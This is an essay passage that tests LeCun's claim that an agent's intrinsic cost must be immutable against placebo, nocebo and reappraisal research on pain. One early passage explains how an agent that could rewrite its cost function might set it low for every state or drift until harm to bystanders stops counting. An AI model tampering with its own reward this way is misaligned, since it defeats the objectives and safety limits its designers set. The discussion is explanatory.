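# Learned Control of Pain, Hunger and Pleasure, and Whether a Reward Function Can Be Fixed

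## The claim that a reward function must not learn, and how human evidence can test it

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to how good or bad the present state is for an agent. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. Engineers often reverse the sign and call the rule a cost function, so a high reward is a low cost and the agent's task is to keep its cost down over time.

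The number covers only the present. The penalty for touching a hot pan is high, but it is almost zero while the hand is still moving towards the pan, even half a second before the burn. To act sensibly, an agent also needs to predict future penalties. In machine learning, where programs improve through experience, the agent usually improves these predictions by encountering hot pans, storing what happened next and correcting its forecasts. It uses the reward function as the standard for those corrections, and a designer has to decide whether experience may change the reward function too.

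Some designers hold that an agent's own learning cannot, or must not, change its basic reward function. This is called the immutable reward assumption. It appeals partly because animals seem to work this way. Burns hurt and food pleases the hungry, and nobody seems to have learned either response or to be able to unlearn it.

Yet people do gain some control over pain, hunger and pleasure. A dummy pill can relieve pain (the placebo effect), and so can deliberately reinterpreting the sensation (reappraisal). Meditation can make pain less distressing. In biofeedback, people watch a live readout of their own body or brain activity and learn to change it. Adults come to enjoy coffee and chillies that they disliked as children, and people tend to get hungry at their usual mealtimes. Learning has changed something in all six cases, but not necessarily the reward function. It could have changed the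 function's inputs, or how the person responds to its output.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) states the assumption unusually explicitly. LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, posted it on OpenReview, a site for research manuscripts, as a position paper setting out a plan for a machine that nobody had yet built. He is now executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and still a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

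The proposed agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a short-term memory stores what happened, and a configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand. To plan, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module rates each state. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost is low. The agent then carries out the first step and starts again.

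The cost module produces a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is a state of the world, either the present one or one that the world model has imagined, and C(s) is the total cost of that state. IC(s) is the intrinsic cost, the discomfort of being in s at this moment. TC(s) is the trainable cost, which comes from a part called the critic and predicts intrinsic cost still to come. Each part is itself a weighted sum:

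IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Σ means "add up". The index i runs through the agent's basic drives, and ICᵢ(s) is the cost that drive i assigns to state s. For example, IC₁ might respond to heat and IC₂ to a low battery. The weight uᵢ sets how much drive i currently counts. Similarly, j runs through the critic's separate forecasts, TCⱼ(s) is forecast j, and vⱼ is its weight.

LeCun's list of intrinsic terms for a robot includes excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage, and low energy reserves. He labels these "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears". Other terms could reward the robot for standing up, meeting something new, or having human company and praise. Pain corresponds to a high intrinsic cost, and pleasure to a low or negative one. Meta AI's preview of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also lists the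 violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints, so the module would hold safety rules as well as bodily needs.

The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost a short time ahead. The memory stores triples of a time τ, the state s at that time and its intrinsic cost. To learn, the critic retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost recorded a short interval δ later, and adjusts to reduce the squared error ‖IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ)‖². LeCun applies the same division to human emotions, suggesting that pain, pleasure and hunger may come from something like the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome, from something like the critic.

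The intrinsic terms never learn. LeCun writes that the module must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent "behavioral collapse" or an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to reconstruct. Such an agent learns mostly to lower its cost. If learning could also change the rule that computes the cost, the easiest way to lower it would be to make the rule return a low number for every state, and a robot with that rule would have no reason to prefer a full battery to an empty one. Drift would happen more slowly, through small revisions that each lowered the cost of some task and together could erode the penalty for hurting a bystander.

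This argument is persuasive against letting an agent lower its cost by rewriting its cost function. It is weaker against a cost function that changes through a process that gains nothing from lowering the cost. LeCun's paper contains no experiment on this, and he calls the parallels with the brain "somewhat speculative", so human evidence cannot refute his design. It can test the comparison with pain and hunger, and the claim that the function must be immutable. If people's basic reward functions do change through learning, and people mostly neither collapse nor drift, then not every stable agent needs an immutable reward function.

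The immutability also covers only the terms ICᵢ, while the configurator sets the weights uᵢ. The same state can therefore have a higher intrinsic cost during one task than during another, even though every term is unchanged. The equations also allow a weight to fall to zero, which would leave that drive with no effect. LeCun suggests that simple reweighting may suit the intrinsic cost, because more complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He thinks the critic can tolerate more flexible adjustment. But he also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. A fixed rule may also take learned inputs, since the perception module is trainable, and choosing good terms to fix is itself a hard problem.

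### Four places where learning could act

The equations suggest four ways learning can change what an agent feels or pursues. An input change alters the signal that reaches the reward function, so the same burn registers as a milder one. A weight change alters uᵢ, the current influence of a drive, as when a runner in the last mile of a race lets sore feet count for less. A prediction change alters the critic's forecast, as when a patient learns that a twinge in the back does not mean injury and stops dreading the next hour. A rule change alters ICᵢ itself, so the same signal with the same weight produces a different amount of discomfort. Only a rule change would contradict the immutable reward assumption.

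For example, an agent might have only one drive, to avoid heat. Its sensor reads 4, the module assigns a cost of 2 per unit of heat, and the weight is 1, so the immediate cost is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. If the critic predicts a further cost of 6, the total is 14. The table shows what happens when learning changes one quantity at a time. It keeps the prediction at 6 except in the last row, although a real critic would eventually adapt to a lower intrinsic cost.

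| What learning changed | Heat reading | Rate per unit | Weight | Immediate cost | Forecast | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Weight | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rule | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Prediction | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

An observer cannot tell the four changes apart from the total alone. If the observer also sees the immediate penalty, they can identify the prediction change, which leaves the penalty for the heat at 8 and improves only the forecast. The other three changes all lower that penalty to 4, so they still look alike. This matters for human studies because they usually rely on ratings. Someone who now rates a hot probe as a 4 may be describing a weaker signal or a milder response to the same signal, and may also be including some relief about what comes next.

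A change in weight is especially hard to tell from a change in rule because the output depends on the product of the two, so even an exact measurement of the heat reading would not separate them. In LeCun's design the configurator sets weights for the task at hand, so a weight change should come and go with the task, whereas a new rule would apply in every task. A positive weight also scales all the costs of a drive by the same factor, so severe heat stays worse than mild heat and neither can become pleasant. If a sensation changes from bad to good while the signal stays the same, reweighting that drive cannot explain the change, though reweighting another drive might.

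### Pain and pleasure in the nervous system

The human brain has no part labelled "intrinsic cost", so the four-way division must be translated into things that laboratories can measure. The closest match to the heat reading is nociception, which the International Association for the Study of Pain defines as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" (quoted in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*). Specialised nerve endings turn intense heat, pressure or chemical irritation into electrical signals, which pass through the spinal cord to the brain. Pain is the conscious experience, and *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) points out that each can occur without the other: nociception often triggers a shift of posture that a person never notices, and people feel pain in limbs they have lost.

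The brain can also change its own input through descending pain control, in which pathways from the cortex run through the brainstem to the spinal cord and weaken or strengthen incoming nociceptive signals there. The best-known route passes through the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, to the rostral ventromedial medulla, which contains "ON" cells that strengthen these signals and "OFF" cells that weaken them. A belief could therefore reduce pain by changing the input at the spinal cord, without changing the reward function.

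The body makes morphine-like substances called endogenous opioids, which act along these pathways and elsewhere in the brain. The drug naloxone blocks their receptors, so an experimenter can use it to test whether a given kind of relief depends on these opioids. Van Strien and Hollmann write that descending pathways play a key part in both pain relief from opioid drugs and the placebo effect.

Two patterns of brain activity roughly gauge what happens further up. Both come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve activity. *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) describes one of them, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS). The researchers applied heat at four calibrated levels to the forearms of 20 volunteers and used machine learning to find the weighted pattern of activity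 that best predicted their pain ratings. Applying this pattern to a new scan gives a single number. In 33 other volunteers, that number distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity, and in another group it fell substantially under the opioid drug remifentanil.

The Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) captures variation in pain that the NPS misses. Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, took scans from 137 people, statistically removed the effects of stimulus intensity and the NPS, and fitted a second pattern to the remaining variation in pain ratings. In 46 other people, SIIPS accounted for 6.7% of the trial-to-trial variation in pain that the NPS did not explain, and the NPS accounted for 6.3% that SIIPS did not. In a test of expectation, seventeen volunteers learned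 that one sound signalled high pain and another low pain, then received the same medium heat after each. They rated it 5.08 on average after the "high" sound and 3.42 after the "low" one. SIIPS statistically mediated the effect of the sounds on the ratings, and the NPS did not.

The NPS is an imperfect measure of the input, and SIIPS is an imperfect measure of everything that happens to it afterwards. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, note that the NPS follows felt pain more closely than it follows the stimulus, and that it responds more strongly when the same heat hurts more. Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, found that the NPS does not respond to pain alone, since it also rose when volunteers breathed against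 a resistance, waited for the resistance to begin, or tapped their fingers together. SIIPS includes areas that receive nociceptive signals, such as the insula and thalamus. It also doesn't distinguish between three of the four places of change, because a new weight, a new forecast and a new rule could all show up in it. If the NPS stays steady while SIIPS shifts, that is fair evidence against a large change in the input, but little evidence about which of the other three changes took place.

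The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to get it, and traced the two to partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stop seeking food, but their faces still show the usual signs of enjoyment when they taste sugar water. Liking more closely matches immediate reward, and wanting depends heavily on prediction, so a person who has stopped craving a food may still enjoy it as much as before.

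### Observations that can tell the four apart

Woo and colleagues (2015) applied a standard from neuropsychology for deciding that two processes are distinct. They call processes "separately modifiable" when one manipulation changes the first but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first. The same standard suits the four places of change, and four kinds of observation help to apply it.

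One test is to measure the signal early in its path, before it can reach anything like a reward system. Only the input row of the table has a different heat reading. If a treatment halves both the spinal cord response and the reported pain, the input has changed, and that may fully explain the drop in pain. If the early signal stays the same while the pain falls, the cause must be later in the path. But measurements in the human spinal cord are still hard to interpret. Woo and colleagues (2015) mention a few studies in which mental states altered activity there, and judge it unclear whether the effects are large enough to account for all the change in pain.

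Transfer to untrained stimuli provides another kind of evidence. Suppose somebody has learned to tolerate heat on the left forearm whenever a blue light is on. If the benefit disappears without the light, it probably depends on a prediction tied to the light or on a weight that the light activates. A new rule for heat should also work on the right forearm, in another room and without the light. If the benefit extends to pressure and electric shock, the change affects pain in general. Wide transfer does not prove a rule change, because descending control can damp signals from much of the body at once. Transfer tests therefore need an early measurement as well.

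Experimenters can also remove the expectation or the effort, by telling the volunteer that the cream was inert or asking a meditator to stop meditating, and see whether the relief lasts. In the numerical example, a corrected forecast goes back from 2 to 6 and the total returns to 14, while a changed rate stays at 1 and the total stays at 10. Relief that ends with the belief or the effort very likely came from a change in prediction or weight. Relief that continues is harder to interpret, because a conditioned response, built up by repeated pairing, can persist in someone who no longer believes in the treatment.

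Drugs that block specific receptors can show which chemicals a learned form of pain relief depends on. If naloxone abolishes the relief, endogenous opioids were carrying it, and descending control is a likely route. This does not prove that descending control is responsible, because opioid receptors are also found in brain areas that deal with emotion and reward, where blocking them could interfere with a weight or a rule. If the relief survives an adequate dose, it probably does not depend on opioids, but it could still act through other chemical routes to the spinal cord.

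None of these is a positive test for a rule change, so the case for one has to be made by eliminating the alternatives. That requires an unchanged early signal and a lower penalty that holds across tasks and settings and persists without expectation or effort. This demanding standard favours the immutable reward assumption, because a coarse instrument can easily miss a small change in the rule or make it look like a change in weight.

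## Placebo pain relief

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill or a drug-free cream. Pain often fades by itself, so a patient who feels better after taking a sugar pill might have improved without it. To measure the placebo's effect, experimenters apply the same painful stimulus with and without the sham treatment and compare the pain ratings. They call the difference placebo analgesia.

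People can learn placebo pain relief through suggestion, when someone they trust tells them that the treatment works, or through conditioning, when they repeatedly feel less pain while using it. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* describes an early conditioning experiment in which volunteers wore an inert cream while receiving electrical stimulation too weak to hurt. After several pairings, a stronger current hurt them less with the cream on. Most laboratories now combine the two methods because this usually gives a larger effect.

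### A sham painkiller in the scanner

*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest brain-imaging study of placebo pain relief. The volunteers, aged 30 to 43, came from a register of twins in Colorado. The analysis of brain scans included 392 of them, and the analysis of pain ratings included 374.

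The experimenters began with suggestion. They showed each volunteer two identical creams, describing one as "Prodicaine, an effective pain-relieving drug" and the other as a control cream with no effects. They then put the creams on different fingers of the volunteer's left hand. The staff wore lab coats, a supposed earlier participant gave a testimonial on video, and forms with realistic drug-company logos listed Prodicaine's side effects.

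Conditioning followed in two rounds. In the first, the volunteers wore a heating device that gave no heat, and saw pain ratings supposedly from previous participants. The ratings were high for the control finger and low for the Prodicaine finger. The second round used real heat. The experimenters said every stimulus was equally strong, but secretly set the device to 47.5 or 48 °C on the control finger and only 44 or 44.5 °C on the Prodicaine finger, so that the volunteers would feel the "drug" working.

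The test took place in the scanner, and this time both fingers received the same heat, at 46.5, 47 or 47.5 °C for ten seconds. On other trials a device pressed on the fingers hard enough to hurt. The training had not used pressure, so these trials tested whether the relief would transfer to another kind of pain.

People reported less pain with Prodicaine than with the control cream. On a scale where 0 meant no pain, 0.172 meant moderate pain and 1 meant the worst pain imaginable, ratings for heat averaged 0.183 with the control cream and 0.129 with Prodicaine, a drop of about 30%. The average drop was about half as large as its standard deviation across people (d = 0.53). Ratings for pressure fell from 0.134 to 0.097 (d = 0.34).

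The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), the brain pattern that follows the strength of a painful stimulus, hardly differed between the two creams, with an effect size of 0.04 for heat and −0.02 for pressure. Because a study can miss an effect by being too small, the researchers also calculated how well the data fitted a model with no effect. The odds favoured no effect by about 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. SIIPS, which captures variation in pain that the NPS misses, did fall, by d = 0.19 for heat and 0.15 for pressure.

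These numbers are easier to judge in degrees. Raising the heat by 1 °C, from the lowest test level to the highest, increased the ratings by 0.41 standard deviations and the NPS by 0.25. The sham cream lowered the ratings by 0.36, about as much as cooling the device by 0.9 °C. If the cream had affected the brain as cooling does, the NPS should have fallen by roughly 0.21, but it fell by 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to a fall of 0.10. SIIPS fell as much as it would have if the device had been cooled by 0.7 °C. The conversion is rough because ratings did not rise evenly with temperature, but an undetected drop in the NPS could explain at most half of the relief.

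Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found nearly the same result in a larger sample. Across 603 participants in 20 studies, placebos lowered reported pain by d = 0.66 and the NPS by d = 0.08. The NPS effect was statistically significant, so placebos may reduce the nociceptive response a little, but the NPS effect was only about an eighth the size of the effect on ratings.

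The NPS is a single number, so it could miss a change confined to one area. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) therefore searched the whole brain in the same 603 people. Placebos slightly reduced pain-related activity in the right insula, the cerebellum and a few other areas, with every effect size below 0.2. People who reported more relief also tended to show larger reductions in the insula and thalamus, both of which receive nociceptive signals. But the insula also responds to emotion and many other things, and the study did not determine whether the reductions reflected weaker nociception or a different evaluation of it.

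Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found a similar correlation with the NPS, which fell furthest in the people who reported the most relief. This could mean that some people damp the incoming signal, even though the average doesn't show it. However, fingers differ in sensitivity. Someone whose Prodicaine finger was the less sensitive one would report less pain there and show a lower NPS even if the cream had no effect. The experimenters assigned the creams so that these differences cancelled out in the average, but the differences still affect a correlation between people.

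In the pressure trials, activity in parts of the insula, thalamus and mid-cingulate cortex rose under the placebo, even though people reported less pain. One possible explanation in the paper is that these areas respond partly to prediction errors, the differences between what a person expects and what they receive. The same pressure would then produce a larger error in someone who expects very little pain. If so, the nociceptive signal arrived at full strength and the relief came later in the pathway.

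### Blocking the body's own opioids

Other evidence suggests that placebos can act at lower levels of the pain system. In *The mechanism of placebo analgesia*, Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978) gave patients either naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo three and four hours after surgery to remove impacted wisdom teeth. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which drug each patient received. Patients on naloxone reported significantly more pain. The increase appeared among those who had responded to a placebo, which suggested that their relief had come from endogenous opioids.

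Naloxone might make pain worse by itself, and the experiment lacked the control groups to check. A better design uses four groups. Two receive a placebo and two do not, and within each pair one group secretly gets naloxone and the other salt water. If naloxone raises pain equally with and without the placebo, it has only made everybody more sensitive to pain. If it closes the gap between the placebo and no-placebo groups, opioids were producing the relief.

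According to *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* (2022), later studies confirmed the 1978 finding, and in 1984 Levine and Fields proposed that placebo relief has an opioid component and a non-opioid one. This would explain the mixed results described in *Naltrexone during pain conditioning* (2020), in which opioid blockers abolished placebo relief in some studies, reduced it in others, and had no effect in others.

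The opioid response does not seem to require deception. An article by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes an experiment in which people felt less pain after taking a placebo that was openly labelled as one. A hidden injection of naloxone blocked this relief too. In the article, the neuroscientist Fabrizio Benedetti suggests that the ritual of taking a drug may be enough to release opioids. However, the participants may still have half expected the placebo to work, even though they knew it was inert.

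Naloxone studies are good evidence that some placebo relief depends on the body's own opioids, but they cannot show whether those opioids acted through descending control or in brain areas that process value and emotion.

### Signals in the spinal cord

A more direct way to look for an input change is to scan the spinal cord. In *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*, Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009) scanned 15 young men who had all taken part in a placebo study about seven months earlier. They excluded the data of two, one because of excessive movement. In the other 13, they found that a placebo strongly reduced pain-related activity in the spinal cord. This is the clearest human evidence that a placebo can weaken the input, though the sample was small.

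Few groups have followed it up, partly because the cord is thin and moves with each heartbeat and breath (*Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics*, 2023). A newer study, *Cortico-midbrain-spinal mechanisms underlying placebo analgesia* (2026), tested an inert cream on 50 volunteers, using suggestion but no conditioning. The volunteers reported less pain, yet activity in the relevant part of the spinal cord was higher under the placebo than at baseline. This activity also correlated with activity in the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region on the best-known route of descending control. People who expected more pain under the placebo showed a stronger correlation and felt more pain.

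The two results point in opposite directions but don't necessarily contradict each other. Spinal fMRI measures blood oxygen, and nerve cells use oxygen both when they suppress a signal and when they transmit it. Higher activity could therefore mean that cells were suppressing the signal or that the signal was no weaker. The studies also used different induction methods. It is reasonable to believe from this evidence that placebos engage the pathway to the spinal cord, but it is unclear how much of the relief arises there.

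The pathway works in people. In *Simultaneous brain, brainstem, and spinal cord pharmacological-fMRI*, volunteers felt less pain while they concentrated on a demanding task, and the spinal response fell along with the pain. The opioid blocker naltrexone prevented this relief and weakened the connection between the brainstem and the spinal cord. The experiment tested attention rather than placebos, but it shows that a mental state can reduce pain at the first relay through opioids. *Somatotopic organization of brainstem analgesic circuitry* (2025) used a very strong scanner and found that placebo relief on the face, arm and leg changed activity in different places along the periaqueductal gray and the rostral ventromedial medulla, the next station on the route.

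### What training adds to suggestion

A placebo may have to be convincing before it affects nociception. Someone who has only heard that a cream works has less reason to rely on it than someone who has felt it work. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations. It reanalysed individual data from 409 people in 16 of the 20 studies behind the 603-person figures. Five of the 16 studies used suggestion alone and eleven combined it with conditioning.

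Average relief was 9.2 points out of 100 with suggestion alone and 12.2 with conditioning added. The standardised effect doubled, from 0.37 to 0.74, although relief grew by only a third. This is partly because responses varied less among people who had been through conditioning, and a standardised effect gets larger when the spread gets smaller.

Adjusting for age, sex, the level of pain without the placebo and differences between studies reduced the three-point gap to 1.34 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 2.93, which includes zero. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in a single direction (p = 0.049). Conditioning may well add something, but the adjusted figure is weak evidence for it.

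With conditioning, people who reported more relief tended to have a lower NPS response under the placebo (r = −0.19). With suggestion alone, this correlation was weaker (r = −0.10) and not statistically significant. SIIPS showed no such difference between the methods. Spisak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conditioning gives stronger control over nociception. They also found lower activity in the insula and the primary sensory cortex in studies that included conditioning.

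There are reasons to be careful with this result. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in relief. The paper reports a two-tailed p = 0.034 for the difference between the two correlations, but the reported statistic fits a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed value would be about 0.07. Each laboratory chose its own method, so the 409 people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues used conditioning as well as suggestion and found no average change in the NPS.

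Spisak and colleagues explain the effect of conditioning with a Bayesian account of perception, in which felt pain is a weighted average of the incoming signal and what the person expects. A firmer expectation gets more weight. Suppose the signal alone would produce a pain of 6 and the person expects 2. If the expectation has a weight of a quarter, the person feels ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6 = 5. If training makes the person surer and the weight rises to a half, the same signal produces a pain of 4. The account also fits the smaller spread between people after conditioning, because everyone in a trained group has had a similar experience of relief, whereas the expectations of people who have only heard a promise depend on their own histories.

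### Circuits in mice

Experimenters can switch particular nerve cells on and off in mice, so they can test causes, whereas human imaging mostly finds correlations. In *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024) built a box with two chambers that looked different. For three days one floor was painfully hot, at 48 °C, and the other was a harmless 30 °C, so a mouse could learn that crossing over brought relief. On the test day both floors were at 48 °C. Trained mice preferred the chamber that had been cooler, and after entering it they took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds, and the mice still showed it a week after training.

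Naloxone abolished the relief when given on the test day but not when given during training. The mice therefore needed opioid signalling to produce the relief, but apparently not to learn when to expect it.

The researchers traced the effect to cells that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, to the pontine nucleus, a relay station on the way to the cerebellum. These cells became more active as trained mice crossed between the chambers. Silencing the pathway disrupted the placebo effect, and activating it made even untrained mice show less pain. The pontine nucleus previously had no established role in pain, and it is not part of the classic descending route.

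Giulia Livrizzi, Janie Chang-Weinberg and colleagues describe that route in a 2026 *Neuron* study, which adapted a human placebo procedure to mice. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *The Brain Circuitry of Placebo Pain Relief*, conditioning increased the amount of opioid that a painful stimulus released in the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray. Cells descending from this region were essential for pain relief by both morphine and the placebo. The placebo also required input from the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. An earlier version, *Top-down control of the descending pain modulatory system drives placebo analgesia*, adds that input from the anterior insula was unnecessary, so the effect does not depend on every cortical area involved in pain.

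Ordinary naloxone spreads through the whole body, so the human experiments cannot show where the opioids responsible for placebo relief act. Livrizzi's group used a form of naloxone that stays inactive until light falls on it. This let them block opioid receptors in one small region at a chosen moment, according to UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief*. Blocking the receptors in the periaqueductal gray removed the placebo relief.

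The training also carried over to other kinds of pain, as mice that had learned the placebo response while healthy still showed it after a later injury. This extends the finding by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues that the response transfers from heat to pressure in people. It also fits well with descending control, because a pathway that suppresses signals in the spinal cord could suppress them whether they came from a burn or a wound.

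Placebo pain relief can also be learned by rats. In *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave nerve-injured rats a daily injection of the painkiller gabapentin for four days. On the fifth day, an injection of salt water also relieved their pain. The relief depended on a pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex to the periaqueductal gray. Certain cells normally inhibit this pathway, and opioids lift this inhibition by quieting those cells. Gabapentin isn't an opioid, so the rats had not simply learned to reproduce its chemistry.

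### Why mice and people may differ

Placebo relief in these rodents required opioids and descending pathways, while in the largest human study the nociceptive signature did not change on average. The species may truly differ, but differences in method could explain much of the discrepancy.

Differences in training may help explain the different results. According to BrainPost's *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?*, Livrizzi's mice were trained with cues paired with morphine. The people in Colorado were trained in a single visit, with a cream, a video and a heating device that was secretly made cooler. A powerful drug probably produces more thorough learning than a difference of 3.5 °C. The drug cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen's mice received none during training and naloxone still abolished their relief. But Chen's mice trained for three days, and they learned to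 associate relief with escaping a floor that burned their feet.

Placebo relief may also depend on how severe the pain is. Most of the ratings from the Colorado volunteers were below "moderate", and weak pain may leave little for descending control to reduce. Spisak and colleagues found that relief grew by 0.30 points for each extra point of pain reported without the placebo. Some of that increase occurs because a higher rating can fall further.

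The studies also used different measures. Livrizzi's group measured opioid release in a small region of the midbrain, whereas the NPS combines blood-oxygen changes from many areas into one score. A modest reduction in the input might leave that score nearly unchanged. A mouse that licks its paw later than usual could be in less pain, or it could be behaving differently for some other reason. Chen's mice, for instance, showed no advantage when the experimenters blocked the opening to keep them in the second chamber. Their relief depended on having crossed over, not just on being in a place they associated with comfort.

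### Changed feeling or changed reporting

Human pain ratings have a similar problem. Volunteers who hear that a cream is a painkiller can guess which finger is supposed to hurt less, and may give it lower numbers to be helpful or because they doubt their own impression. Psychologists call these influences demand characteristics. The effect's transfer to pressure does not rule them out, because volunteers who wish to please could lower their pressure ratings just as easily. The Colorado procedure could also have changed how people used the rating scale, since it showed them dozens of low ratings for the Prodicaine finger before they gave their own.

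Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues offer three arguments that provide a little reassurance. Their effect on ratings was no larger than in other placebo studies, but those studies are open to the same pressures. SIIPS changed along with the ratings, but it was built to predict ratings, so it may include activity involved in choosing a number. Finally, people with higher expectations of Prodicaine did not show a larger change in SIIPS. The researchers say that future work must establish whether the evaluative changes in SIIPS are trivial biases or have lasting consequences. Asking about unpleasantness as well as intensity did not help to separate feeling from judgement, because the two ratings rose and fell almost perfectly together.

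The naloxone results are better evidence that people are not just being polite. Blocking opioid receptors should not change the ratings of someone who is only being polite, particularly when nobody in the room knows who received the drug. Rodents also show less pain, and they don't know what the experimenter hopes to find. Placebos therefore very likely change what people feel, at least in settings where naloxone abolishes the relief. It is unknown how much of a typical drop in laboratory ratings is a change in feeling and how much is only a change in reporting. Any part that is only reporting belongs to none of the four places of change, since the person's pain would be unchanged.

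### Learning to feel more pain

The same learning can also increase pain. A nocebo effect is an increase in pain, or another harm, that comes from expecting it. *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* (2021) describes a study in which researchers gave volunteers an inert cream and told them it contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. After conditioning, heat hurt more where the cream was. Activity in the spinal cord also increased, mostly at the spot that responded to painful heat in general. This looks like descending control changing the input in a way that increased pain.

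People acquire nocebo responses as well as placebo ones, which suggests that this learning follows what they expect, whether or not the result is more comfortable. This bears on the argument that an agent able to alter its own cost would learn to minimize it, because such an agent would acquire only placebo responses.

### Which of the four places changed

People given a sham cream primarily learn to predict that pain will be mild on the treated finger. The clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment that used cues instead of creams. In *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, 40 volunteers received one signal that usually came before strong heat and another that usually came before weak heat. Both signals sometimes preceded the same medium heat, and people rated it as more painful after the "strong" signal. The experimenters then swapped the signals'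 meanings three times. The ratings changed to match, both in people who had been told about the swaps and in people who had to discover them. A rule that assigns a negative value to heat would not reverse whenever the signals swapped meanings, so this is strong evidence that people's predictions changed.

In LeCun's equations, a better forecast lowers only the trainable cost, not the present discomfort. Placebo relief doesn't fit this division neatly, because people report less pain while the heat is on their skin. The forecast could reduce that pain in two ways. It could combine with the incoming signal late in the pathway, as in the Bayesian account, which fits a steady NPS and a lower SIIPS. Or it could trigger descending control that weakens the signal itself, in which case learning changes the input by changing the prediction. The rodent circuits, the naloxone results and the 2009 spinal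 scans fit this second possibility.

The late route probably accounts for most of the relief in an ordinary laboratory study with people, and the descending route probably accounts for a larger share after long or drug-based training. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that protecting the early signal might help people correct their expectations. If expecting less pain always weakened that signal, people would have little chance to find out that they were wrong.

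A change in the weight given to pain is harder to exclude. Someone who believes a painkiller is working might give pain less weight, which could also lower SIIPS. None of the experiments distinguished this from a new forecast. Doing so would require testing whether people under a placebo also give pain less weight in their choices, for instance by accepting more heat for the same reward.

There is little sign of a change in the rule for pain. Outside the two-chamber box, Chen's trained mice were as sensitive to heat, pressure and chemical irritation as untrained mice, whereas a new rule would have applied everywhere. The evidence hardest to reconcile with this reading is a 2015 experiment, cited by Spisak and colleagues, in which several days of conditioning produced relief that persisted after people learned the treatment was fake and stopped expecting it to work. A rule change would produce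 relief that persists without expectation, but so would an ordinary conditioned response, and the relief was still a response to a particular treatment. In the experiment with reversing signals, the rostral ventromedial medulla likewise kept responding according to the meanings people had learned first, long after their ratings had changed. Some of this learning evidently outlasts belief in a part of the brainstem that controls the input to the reward function.

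## Changing pain and desire by reinterpreting them

A sham painkiller works because somebody has persuaded the patient that it will. People can also deliberately change what a sensation or prospect means to them without any treatment, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. For example, a patient having an injection might think of the sting as the vaccine going in.

Reappraisal differs from distraction, in which the patient counts backwards and pays less attention to the needle, and from suppression, in which the patient feels the same sting but keeps a straight face. A demanding task can weaken pain signals in the spinal cord, so experimenters who want to isolate the effect of reinterpretation have to keep people's attention on the sensation.

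Reappraisal seems to change brain responses as well as what people report. *Mapping the Digital Mind*, a 2026 meta-analysis of electrical brain recordings, pooled 14 studies in which 824 people reinterpreted negative stimuli. The late positive potential, a brain response that appears 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after an emotional stimulus, was smaller during reappraisal than during passive viewing (d = −0.65). The exact figure may be unreliable, because the 14 results varied far less than chance differences between samples would normally produce.

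### Imagining heat as worse or milder

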